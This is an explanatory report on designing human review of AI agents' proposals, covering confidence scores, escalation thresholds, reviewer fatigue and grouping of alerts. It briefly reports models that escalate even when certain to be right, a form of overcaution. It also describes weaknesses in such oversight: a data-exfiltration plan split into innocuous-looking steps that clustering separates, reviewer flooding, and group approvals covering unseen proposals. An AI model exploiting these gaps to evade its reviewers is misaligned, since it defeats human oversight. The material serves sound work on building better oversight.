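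Agents do much worse at judging long tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model then inspected the finished code, without running it, and estimated the probability that it was correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
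| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The low AUROC is a bigger problem for a reviewer than the overconfidence, which is fairly easy to correct. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to fit the outcomes, its ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling can't improve the order of the estimates, which is close to random.

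Telling the second copy to look for bugs also reduced overconfidence. In one task, the ordinary check gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. The search for bugs found that another part of the program would discard the new data, which lowered the estimate to 25%, and the fix did fail. Across all tasks, ranking improved for Claude (from 0.55 to 0.64) and Gemini (from 0.51 to 0.57) but not for GPT. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, these changes could be due to chance. The search also cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

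A drop in confidence during a task may not help identify failures either. Confidence fell as the work went on in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but by about the same amount in successful and failed runs. An organisation that escalated whenever confidence dropped would therefore interrupt both kinds of run about equally often.

These models are now about a year old, but later studies also found overconfidence. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 questions that required several searches. It succeeded more often than an older, smaller model (72% vs. 66%) but estimated its own success less accurately, with an error of 0.25 vs. 0.13 on a version of ECE for multi-step tasks. Gemini was overconfident at every step. The smaller model was underconfident early in a run and overconfident later, so averaging over all steps hid part of the problem.

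*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) finds that the amount of reasoning had almost no effect on how much agents overestimated their results, but that giving them more information about the task reduced it. Training may help more than extra reasoning. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent rewarded for confidence that matched its results. It learned to predict earlier in a run which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. Such a confidence score could direct a reviewer to difficult kinds of work, but it might not help the reviewer pick out the failures among several attempts at the same task.

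Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Confidence scores are therefore probably least reliable for plausible errors, which human reviewers also tend to miss.

### How ranking changes the reviewer's workload

Even modest differences in ranking can matter a great deal in practice. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and a percentage for its confidence. Answers below a threshold went to a clinician, and the rest went through. If $c$ is *coverage*, the share of proposals decided without a human, $a$ the accuracy of those decisions and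 $h$ the accuracy of the human reviews, then the reliability of the whole arrangement is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. They required convincing statistical evidence that reliability was at least 76%:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.601 | 0.681 |
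| Cases sent to a human | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The two systems were only 0.3 points apart in unaided accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review. At 1,000 proposals a day, that means 96 more reviews, which exceeds one person's daily limit of 84.

The formula also gives an estimate of how much the scores contributed. If the same number of cases had gone to humans at random, reliability would have been about 80% for GPT-5.4 and 78% for Sonnet 5. Choosing cases by confidence added about 3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 8 for Sonnet 5. These estimates are rough because the unaided accuracies come from the half of the cases used to choose the thresholds.

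Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human reviews would be right 90% of the time, whichever cases the system sent, but no clinician reviewed the cases. The assumption may be optimistic, since people and AI systems often find the same cases difficult, and reviewers who see the system's answer may follow it. Because Sonnet 5 ranked the cases better, it would still have met the target with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 needed 81%.

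The exact gap in workload is less certain than the general point, because a system that outputs only a few different confidence percentages offers only a few possible thresholds, and may have to send far more cases to humans than the target requires. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and ranked its answers better, yet it needed 61.9% review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro output only five different confidence values, and meeting the target required reviewing everything.

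The 76% target is also low for medical work, and it counts every wrong answer equally, however serious. At a target of 85%, all 16 systems needed human review of more than 90% of cases. This is largely because the researchers added a 5-point safety margin when choosing thresholds, so a target of 85% meant aiming for 90%, the most that the assumed reviewers could achieve.

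## Setting the threshold for human review

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold to meet a reliability target. An organisation can also calculate a threshold from the costs of reviews and mistakes. The calculation is short, but it assumes that the reviewer always has time for one more proposal, and most of the difficulties come from that assumption.

### When a review is worth its cost

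Suppose a proposal is harmful with probability $p$, the harm would cost $L$, a review costs $c$, and the reviewer catches harm with probability $r$. Without a review, the expected loss is $pL$. With a review, the organisation pays $c$ and still suffers the loss if the reviewer misses the harm, which makes $c + (1-r)\,pL$ in total. The review is worthwhile if

$$c + (1-r)\,pL < pL, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{rL}$$

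Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle, which is to choose whichever decision has the lowest expected cost.

If a review takes 4 minutes, a harmful proposal does 2,000 minutes of damage and the reviewer catches 80% of harm, the threshold is 4/(0.8 × 2,000) = 0.25%. If the reviewer catches only 20%, it rises to 1%. The worse reviewer is sent fewer proposals, even though more harm then gets through, because each review prevents a quarter as much damage and is less often worth the time. An organisation in this position would gain more by improving the catch rate $r$ than by adjusting the threshold.

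Published versions of the rule often leave out $r$. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an AI agent should escalate when its probability of being right falls below $1 - c/L$, which is the rule above applied to a reviewer who never makes a mistake. With the costs above, the agent would escalate when its probability of error exceeds 0.2%. That threshold is nearly correct for the better reviewer and five times too low for the worse one.

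The formula also leaves out mistaken rejections. If the better reviewer rejects 3% of harmless proposals and each mistaken rejection takes 30 minutes to sort out, the threshold rises from 0.25% to about 0.31%.

Letting the human make the decision instead of only vetoing it changes the threshold more, because the human can then introduce new errors. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives the threshold for a junior AI agent that can hand its task to a senior one. Once the junior has finished, it should hand over if its chance of being wrong exceeds the senior's by more than the cost of the handover divided by the cost of an error. With a senior that is right 90% of the time and the costs above, the threshold is a 10.2% chance that the junior is wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of harm and can only veto should review every proposal with more than a 0.22% chance of harm.

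### Chow's rule and automatic blocking

Chow published the classic rule of this kind in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for an error and $c$ for declining, the system should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds $c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with $c = 0.2$. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, no if it is below 20%, and declines in between.

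That system has two thresholds because it can be confident in either direction. An approval gate also has two if it is allowed to block proposals without human review. Suppose blocking a harmless proposal loses 60 minutes. With the reviewer who catches 80% of harm, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to allow proposals with less than a 0.25% chance of being harmful, review those between 0.25% and about 12%, and block the rest automatically. With the reviewer who catches 20%, human review is worthwhile only between 1% and 3.4%. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes social media platforms that use two thresholds in this way, with human moderators judging the posts in the middle.

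*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct, and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, likewise warns against using the rule with confidence scores estimated from data, as nearly all real scores are. An approval gate might therefore use one threshold for deletions and another for outgoing messages. If the scores for deletions are a quarter of what they should be but the scores for messages are correct, the threshold for deletions should be a quarter of the calculated one.

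### The thresholds that models already have

An agent that decides when to ask a person has a threshold even if nobody chose one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight language models, using tasks such as predicting whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers considered a comment toxic. Each prompt stated how accurate a simple prediction rule was for similar cases. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. Its implicit threshold was the stated accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

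This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. By the cost rule, 53% makes sense if an error is about twice as bad as an escalation, and 91% if it is about eleven times as bad. The fitted threshold was above 100% for two other models, so they would tend to escalate even when certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. These values may well differ for newer models, but a developer who switches models could still double the reviewer's workload without changing any setting.

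Stating the costs in the prompt helped some models more than others. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, its share of correct decisions to act or escalate rose only from 62% to 64%, or to 79% with extended reasoning as well. Stating the costs and adding extended reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share from 65% to 87%. Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected-cost calculation produced almost perfect decisions, even on a task it had not been trained on. However, the prompt supplied the accuracy figure for that calculation. Without it, the trained model made up its own figures, and its share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. Agents at work usually have to estimate their own accuracy, which they do badly on long tasks, so it seems safer to keep the threshold in ordinary software outside the model, where the organisation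 can see and change it.

### A day with 84 reviews

In the running example, 10 of the 1,000 daily proposals are harmful, so one picked at random has a 1% chance of being harmful, which is above the 0.25% threshold. Without a score to tell the proposals apart, all 1,000 would therefore need review under the cost rule, although one person has time for 84.

Suppose that a scoring system offers two thresholds. The higher one flags 80% of harmful proposals and 5% of harmless ones, which sends about 58 proposals to the reviewer, 8 of them harmful. The lower one flags 90% and 15%, which sends about 158, 9 of them harmful. If the reviewer takes those 158 in random order and stops after 84, they will reach fewer than 5 harmful proposals on average. The lower threshold catches fewer harmful proposals because nearly all the additional proposals it flags are harmless.

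| Policy | Reviews | Harmful proposals reached | Caught if $r$ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from all 1,000 | 84 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Higher threshold | 58 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Lower threshold, random order | 84 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Lower threshold, highest scores first | 84 | 8.3 | 6.6 |

Sorting the queue by score removes most of this loss. Reviewers then start with the 58 proposals that the higher threshold would have flagged. The other 26 they review come from the 100 proposals between the two thresholds, only one of which is harmful, so they add about 0.3 of a harmful proposal a day. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives a similar policy for a related problem, in which humans can check only a limited number of an AI system's reports. The best policy there is to escalate the most informative reports first and choose at random only among those tied at the cut-off.

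A real queue can't be sorted this way, because proposals arrive all day and agents are waiting for answers. The reviewer can instead take the highest-scoring proposal waiting at that moment, which keeps part of the benefit. Low-scoring proposals may then never be reviewed, so the organisation has to decide in advance whether they proceed or stay blocked.

Sorting also helps only as much as the scores allow. The next table assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and harmless proposals. It gives the number of harmful proposals among the 84 with the highest scores:

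| AUROC of the score | Harmful proposals among the first 84 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (random) | 0.8 |
| 0.58 | 1.4 |
| 0.64 | 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 4.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.2 |

The two thresholds above correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.95. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, three coding agents judged their own model's work, and the best had an AUROC of 0.58. With scores that poor, reviewing the proposals selected by a threshold would be little better than reviewing a random sample, however carefully the organisation chose the threshold.

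Reviewers also miss more harmful proposals as they tire. Suppose the reviewer's catch rate halves from 80% to 40% after 30 reviews. With the sorted queue, the reviewer would catch about 5 harmful proposals instead of 6.6, if the harmful ones are spread evenly over the first 58. With the random order, the number caught would fall from 3.8 to 2.6. Sorting puts most of the dangerous proposals early in the session, but a reviewer who knows the order might expect to find nothing in the last part and stop looking.

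### The risk-coverage curve

Every threshold fixes a coverage and a *selective risk*, the error rate among the proposals that skip human review. Plotting one against the other for all possible thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve. The running example supplies four points on it:

| Threshold | Coverage | Harmful among those let through | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 100% | 10 of 1,000 | 1.00% |
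| Higher threshold | 94.2% | 2 of 942 | 0.21% |
| The 84 highest scores | 91.6% | 1.7 of 916 | 0.19% |
| Lower threshold | 84.2% | 1 of 842 | 0.12% |

*AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022), which credits the curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener, describes two ways to use it. A designer can set a maximum risk and look for the highest coverage, or set the coverage and look for the lowest risk. An organisation with one reviewer has to set the coverage, because one person can do only 84 reviews a day, which requires a coverage of at least 91.6%. If it instead set a maximum risk of 0.12%, it would need 158 reviews a day, almost the full capacity of two people.

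If the scores are random, the risk equals the overall error rate at every level of coverage, so the curve is flat. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, uses this flat curve as its baseline. In the example, random scores would leave the risk at 1% no matter how many proposals the reviewer examined.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AURC, where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates it by ranking answers from most to least confident, then averaging the error rates among the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on. If only the third of four answers is wrong, these rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is about 0.15. If only the first is wrong, the AURC is about 0.52, because that mistake counts in all four rates.

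*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) estimates a system's expected quality if somebody picks the coverage at random. An organisation that can review only 8% of its proposals uses only a small part of the curve near full coverage, where a system with a better AURC can perform worse.

### A price on the reviewer's attention

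When capacity is limited, each review also uses time that another proposal could have had. The cost rule can include this as a price $\lambda$ on every review:

$$p > \frac{c + \lambda}{rL}$$

The time penalty added to each review should be just large enough to bring the number of reviews down to capacity. In the sorted queue, the last proposals to get a review have a 1% chance of being harmful. With $r = 0.8$, a penalty of 12 minutes per review raises the threshold from 0.25% to 1%. The penalty can also help decide whether to hire a second reviewer. The 74 flagged proposals that the first reviewer never reaches would take a second reviewer about 294 minutes, and catching 80% of the harm in them would prevent about 1,176 minutes of damage. If the second reviewer caught only 20%, the damage prevented would equal the time spent reviewing.

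The value of a reviewer's time depends on the length of the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI drafts and later has to repair the errors it missed. Their threshold for checking a draft is the harm that using the reviewer's time causes by lengthening the queue, divided by both the effectiveness of review and the loss from an error. In one illustration, risky drafts become more common, which raises the team's utilisation from 50% to 62% and more than doubles the average wait. The threshold then rises from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%, and the best checking time for a draft with a 50% chance of error falls by almost three quarters.

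The team therefore checks less when more drafts are dangerous. This happens even without fatigue or bias, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. The figures come from invented parameters, but the effect should occur wherever busy periods are also risky, such as the end of a financial quarter. A reviewer who lets more through on such days may be making the best use of a fixed number of hours rather than being careless.

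An organisation can also change the reviewer hours available or the number of proposals arriving. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and risk level. When the queue exceeds that maximum, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This leaves the threshold unchanged and lets whoever runs the agents see the delay.

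Lykouris and Weng propose a threshold that changes with the number of posts awaiting review. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Because both arrivals and staffing vary over time, a fixed threshold sends reviewers too many posts at some hours and too few at others. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm sends a post to a reviewer only if the loss a review could prevent exceeds the delay it would cause, which the algorithm estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, it substantially outperformed methods that ignored congestion. They assume that moderators always judge posts correctly, so their model probably overstates the benefit of each review.

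Lykouris and Weng also point out that reviewers label only the posts that the system sends them. Nobody learns whether the rest were harmful, so a threshold can be badly wrong without anyone noticing. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, avoids this problem by recording whether each transaction was fraudulent, including blocked ones, but a real organisation has to use some of its reviews to find out. If the reviewer in the example used 4 of the 84 daily reviews on random proposals from below the threshold, where 0.19% are harmful, finding the first harmful one would take about 130 working days on average, even if the reviewer never missed one.

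### Learning to defer

So far, the cost rule has used the same catch rate $r$ for all proposals. But a reviewer may easily spot a delete command that names the wrong folder and rarely notice a subtle billing error. Suppose that both proposals have a 2% chance of being harmful and that the catch rates are 80% and 20%. Reviewing the first prevents 32 minutes of expected damage, and reviewing the second prevents 8. The first should therefore come earlier in the queue, although a score based on risk alone would rank them equally.

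*Learning to defer* is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate when a human would do better than the machine. Chow's rule uses only the machine's uncertainty, but these methods also use past decisions to predict how likely a particular person is to be right about a particular case. If the machine is 70% likely to be right and the person 60%, the machine should keep the case even though it is uncertain.

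With several reviewers, the simplest method gives each case to whoever is most likely to judge it correctly, but one outstanding analyst would then receive every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called DeCCaF that addresses this problem. One model estimates how likely a case is to be fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's daily limit. The second model can learn from past cases that only one analyst judged, which is all the data most organisations have. Earlier methods usually needed every analyst to judge every case.

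Alves and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank-account applications, 1.1% of which were fraudulent. A first model raised alerts, with false alarm rates of 5% or 15%, and DeCCaF divided these alerts among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. They report that DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% across six scenarios with different alert rates and error costs.

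In one scenario with the higher alert rate, DeCCaF's errors cost 3.19 per 100 cases, counting a missed fraud as 1. The cost was about 3.5 with random assignment and 3.55 with an older method that gave each case to the apparently best analyst until that person was full. Planning the batch as a whole therefore improved on random assignment in that scenario, but filling up the best analysts first did not. DeCCaF was significantly better than the older method in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, where a false alarm cost only about 1% as much as a miss, it did no better than random assignment. At that cost ratio, the model of the analysts ranked their chances of being right worse than random guessing would, so the solver had little useful information.

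The experiment gave the classifier and each analyst about a tenth of the alerts, so it tested which cases each should get, but not how many should go to people. The analysts were simulated, with errors that followed a formula, and real analysts may be less predictable. Alves and colleagues note that the system may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose error rate then looks worse than a colleague's. They suggest giving everyone some random cases so that managers can compare analysts fairly.

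### Reviewers who tire

DeCCaF treats an analyst's accuracy as constant until the daily limit. If accuracy declines with each review, an unnecessary escalation in the morning does harm in the afternoon. Suppose that each review lowers the chance of catching harm in every later review by $\delta$, and that the reviewer will still see $m$ harmful proposals that day. The rule becomes

$$p > \frac{c}{rL} + \frac{\delta m}{r}$$

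With $r = 0.8$, four harmful proposals still to come and a decline of a tenth of a percentage point per review, the second term is 0.5%, twice the original threshold. Even slight fatigue could therefore matter more than the 4 minutes a review takes.

Turan simulated this effect in June 2026 with the 125 agent actions that were deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled each action and set a cost for each way of handling it:

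| Turan's label | Let through | Escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

If missing an action in the worst category counts 50 times as much as an unnecessary review, an action that is either safe or in that category is worth escalating at a 2% chance of the latter. With the automated scores available, the best policy under this weighting was to escalate almost everything. The scores had an area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, where lower is better) of 0.374. Because 83 of the 125 actions were in the two dangerous categories, a perfect ranking would score about 0.30 by the usual formula and a random one about 0.66. The scores therefore ranked most actions fairly well, but they were very low for a few dangerous actions, and the heavy weight on misses made those few enough to justify escalating almost everything.

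The labels are open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. They may have estimated the risks similarly but valued the possible losses differently, in which case better scores would not make them agree. The principal, who answers for the result, seems the right person to choose $L$.

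For the fatigue simulation, Turan assumed a reviewer who catches everything up to a certain number of reviews and then loses 2 percentage points with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. The simulation then looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

| Reviews before the decline | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
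|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Simulated safety peaks when 64% to 72% of actions go to the human, and falls if more are escalated. As Turan acknowledges, this peak follows from the assumed fatigue curve, not from observations of people. Anthropic's testers also blocked less often late in a session, which fits the assumption, though fatigue may not have been the reason.

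The location of the peak is a poor guide to other queues. Two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, so a reviewer had to see about that share to have a chance of stopping them. If only 1% were dangerous, the safest escalation rate would probably be far lower. The peak also depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer took the highest scores first, every additional escalation would come after the more dangerous ones and could not reduce the attention they received. In Turan's model, escalating more would then always let less danger through, and the peak would disappear. Fatigue is therefore a reason for a strict threshold mainly where proposals need an answer as they arrive. An attacker can also exploit fatigue by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests.

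*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that decides whether to send each case to a human based on the case and how many cases the human has already handled. It learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions, with a reward for every correct answer and a penalty if the share of cases sent to the human falls outside a set range. It can therefore learn not to send the human a moderately difficult case early on, to save their attention for a harder one later.

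The simulated human improves briefly while warming up, then declines along an S-shaped curve to a minimum, and resets at the next session. Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue, in sessions of 100 or 200 images. FALCON's accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 3 percentage points higher than that of the best of four existing methods on everyday objects, and about 1 to 1.5 points higher on the other sets.

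FALCON's advantage grew with fatigue. On everyday objects, with every method trained for the fatigue pattern being tested, it led by 0.8 points when the human stayed accurate throughout, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue, as expected if the gain comes from tracking workload. Memory alone does not explain that advantage, because adding a memory of earlier cases to an ordinary method helped when few cases went to the human but made results worse when many did.

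Zhang and colleagues also replaced their invented curve with a published one from mammogram reading, in which the share of cancers that radiologists correctly recalled for further tests fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did better than the other methods. However, the simulation still generated the individual decisions, and the simulated human's chance of error depended on workload and not on the difficulty of the image. Real reviewers often find the machine's hard cases hard too, so sending them those cases would probably help less than it does in the simulation.

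## Grouping similar proposals for one decision

Scores and thresholds determine which proposals get reviewed, but a reviewer must still consider each of those separately. If 200 of the day's 1,000 proposals are requests to delete old log files, reviewing them separately takes 800 minutes at 4 minutes each. A reviewer who could decide on all 200 at once might need ten minutes. A single decision works only if the 200 are alike in whatever would make a deletion harmful, and software can group them only by what it can measure.

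### From a list of proposals to one decision

Grouping software first describes each proposal in a form it can compare. The description can be a list of *features*, such as the kind of action, the folder it affects and whether a backup exists. It can also be an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. Embeddings can handle any command without anyone choosing features, but they may give little weight to the detail that matters most. The commands `rm -r /srv/test/cache` and `rm -r /srv/prod/cache` differ by one word, but the second deletes files on the live system.

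The software then needs a distance between proposals. A common choice adds up the differences across all features:

$$d(x,y) = \sum_i |x_i - y_i|$$

If each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no, two deletions that differ only in whether a backup exists are a distance of 1 apart. A designer who thinks the difference between test and live systems matters more can give that feature a larger weight, or forbid groups that mix the two.

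Next, the software forms groups. *Density-based clustering* finds places where many items lie close together. In the older method, DBSCAN, the designer sets a distance and a minimum number of neighbours. The algorithm starts a group with an item that has enough neighbours within that distance and adds those neighbours. It then adds the neighbours of any member that also has enough, until the group stops growing. HDBSCAN uses a range of distances, from strict to loose, instead of a single fixed one. It keeps the groups that persist over much of that range, so it can find 150 nearly identical log deletions and a looser group of 12 configuration changes in the same queue.

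Both methods leave an item ungrouped if it has too few close neighbours. Some other clustering methods force every item into the nearest group, however badly it fits. Leaving unusual proposals ungrouped is safer for an approval queue, because the reviewer then sees them separately. This does not protect against a harmful proposal that looks like harmless ones.

Density-based clustering can also produce long chains, in which A is close to B and B is close to C, but A and C have little in common. A single typical member is therefore a poor summary of the group. It seems better to also show the reviewer the member furthest from it and the one that could do the most damage, along with the number of members and the features on which they differ.

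Finally, the reviewer approves, rejects or splits the group, and the software applies that decision to the proposals in it. The software should lock the list of proposals before the reviewer decides. Otherwise, an approval also covers proposals that arrive later, which the reviewer never saw.

### Duplicates, common causes and plans

Proposals can belong together for different reasons, and the right decision depends on the reason. *Duplicates* are proposals for the same action on the same target. Merging them hides almost no information from the reviewer, provided that nothing relevant has changed between requests.

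Proposals with a *common cause* may differ in their details. For example, 60 agents might ask for permission to read 60 different settings files because an administrator forgot to give them access to a folder. Correcting the access setting is better than approving or rejecting the whole group, because it resolves today's requests and prevents tomorrow's.

The steps of one plan may not resemble each other. An agent might export a customer table, compress the file and upload it to an outside server. A clustering algorithm would probably put these steps in three different groups, among ordinary exports, compressions and uploads, but a reviewer can see the danger only by looking at the three steps together.

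To bundle such steps, software has to link proposals by what they share instead of how similar they are. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (Eckhoff, Flydal and colleagues, 2025) does this for security alerts. The method connects consecutive alerts that involve the same computer, user or network address, then removes connections between alerts that are further apart than a chosen time. Repeated wrong passwords for an account deserve much more attention if the next alert reports a login to that account from a suspicious location. An address that appears everywhere, such as that of a shared proxy server, links unrelated systems unless somebody excludes it. Eckhoff and colleagues expect any grouping method to produce groups that mix genuine and false alerts.

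### Finding the cause of repeated alarms

The best-documented grouping systems handle alerts about computer networks, where overload came early. Julisch's 2001 paper, *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency*, described a request from one of IBM's service divisions for help with intrusion detectors that raised thousands of alarms a day. Julisch argued that operators should find and remove the causes of the alarms. A single cause, such as a misconfigured server, tends to produce similar alarms, so a group of similar alarms probably has one cause. Julisch estimated that a few root causes accounted for about 90% of all alarms.

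The patent application *Method, computer program element and a system for processing alarms* (Dacier and Julisch, 2003) describes software that gives each attribute of an alarm a hierarchy of categories. For example, a timestamp can be classed as Monday, then more broadly as a workday, then as a day of the week. The software counts how many alarms are identical. If no group is large enough, it replaces one attribute with the next broader category in every alarm and counts again, until a "generalised alarm" covers more than the minimum number. The administrator then sees one line, which might report that a certain alarm came from the firewall 4,000 times on workdays, and can repair the fault, block an attacker or filter out such alarms in future.

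The procedure can miss rare attacks, because an alarm that occurs only twice does not reach the minimum group size, so somebody has to look for such attacks in another way. Broader categories also hide detail. An analyst who sees only "workday" cannot tell that one of the 4,000 alarms came at three in the morning, and a filter based on the generalised alarm would silence that one too.

### What DeepCASE saved and lost

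The same security event can be harmless in one situation and part of an attack in another. *DEEPCASE*, by van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, therefore analyzes each event together with up to ten events that preceded it on the same device within a day. By learning to predict the event from the earlier ones, a neural network learns how much weight to give each earlier event. The DBSCAN algorithm then groups events whose weighted histories are similar. An analyst inspects ten examples from each group and assigns a risk level, which the software applies to the other members and to later events that match the group.

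The test data consisted of 10.5 million events from 20 organisations over five months. In the first month, DeepCASE put 94.5% of about 2 million events into 1,642 groups. Inspecting ten events from each group and every ungrouped event would require looking at about 127,000 events, 93.6% fewer than the full set. Ungrouped events made up 87% of those 127,000. Nearly all of them were ungrouped because DeepCASE's network could not predict the event confidently, and only 4% because they had too few neighbours.

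If the same share of an organisation's 1,000 daily proposals stayed ungrouped, they would take up 55 of the reviewer's 84 careful reviews. The remaining 29 would cover ten samples each from only two groups. Agents' commands also vary much more than the 291 event types in the DeepCASE data, so the ungrouped share could well be higher.

In the following months, 86.7% of events matched a known group and received a label automatically. The analysts' total workload fell by 90.5%. van Ede and colleagues compared this with simpler methods on the same data:

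| Method | Events analysts need not inspect | Risk rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| One alert per day for each repeated event | 87.8% | 1.34% |
| Exact matches of an event and its history | 75.7% | 0.01% |
| Clustering without learned weights | 80.6% | 0.01% |
| DeepCASE, automatic labels only | 86.7% | under 0.01% |

Combining each day's repeats of an event into one alert saved about as much work as DeepCASE's automatic labels, without machine learning. However, it gave every event in the alert the most common risk level among them, so it rated far more events too low. DeepCASE's main advantage was therefore that it rated the unusually dangerous events more accurately.

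DeepCASE rated the risk too low for only 47 events, which van Ede and colleagues give as less than 0.001% of cases. That percentage is so small partly because most of the 6 million labelled events were harmless. Among the roughly 35,000 events that were really of medium risk or worse, it underrated 44, which is still a low rate of 0.13%. In one case, it labelled the first sign of a backdoor as mere information, but it recognised another step of every attack that it mislabelled in this way.

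Overestimates of risk were much more common. Of the about 150,600 events labelled "high risk", only 2.3% were actually high risk or attacks. The 90.5% reduction in workload assumes that these automatic labels create no work for analysts. If analysts inspected every event labelled as high risk or as an attack, the reduction would be about 88%.

A larger uncertainty is that no analyst took part in the labelling. The researchers simulated this step with risk levels already in the data, so the simulation included no analyst errors. Ndichu and colleagues still place DeepCASE in their highest class of evidence, which is for field studies with analysts involved. The events were real, but that rating seems too high for the part of the system that depends on human judgment.

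Most research on combining related alerts is further from practical use. Ndichu and colleagues' survey places all 11 representative studies of this kind in the category for public benchmarks and simulated attacks. One study shrank the record of an attack by 97.5% without reducing detection, but Ndichu and colleagues warn that such summaries can obscure rare attack paths. Few of the studies that use graph neural networks measured whether analysts saved time.

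### AlertGuardian and the limits of merging

Cloud computing offers longer practical experience. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a large internet company where more than 70% of services raised at least 200 alerts a minute. Its main component had been running for over a year. On four datasets it removed between 93.8% and 95.5% of alerts, and on one gaming platform daily alerts fell from about 300,000 to 15,000.

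These savings came mostly from filtering rather than from group decisions. The software adds an imaginary alert that fires every minute, then learns which real alerts tend to occur alongside it. An alert that is nearly always present, whether or not anything is wrong, ends up close to the imaginary one, and the software treats it as noise. A language model summarises the remaining alerts.

Yu and colleagues also tested a clustering method that keeps only the alert at the centre of each group. It removed 89% to 91% of alerts but discarded some critical ones, which is the danger of showing a reviewer only a typical member of each group.

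It is harder to tell how many critical alerts AlertGuardian loses, because its published F1 score of 0.92 on the gaming platform combines precision with the share of critical alerts kept. It could have lost almost none of them or up to about 15%. The average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21 after the company introduced the system, but there was no comparison platform, so other improvements may have contributed.

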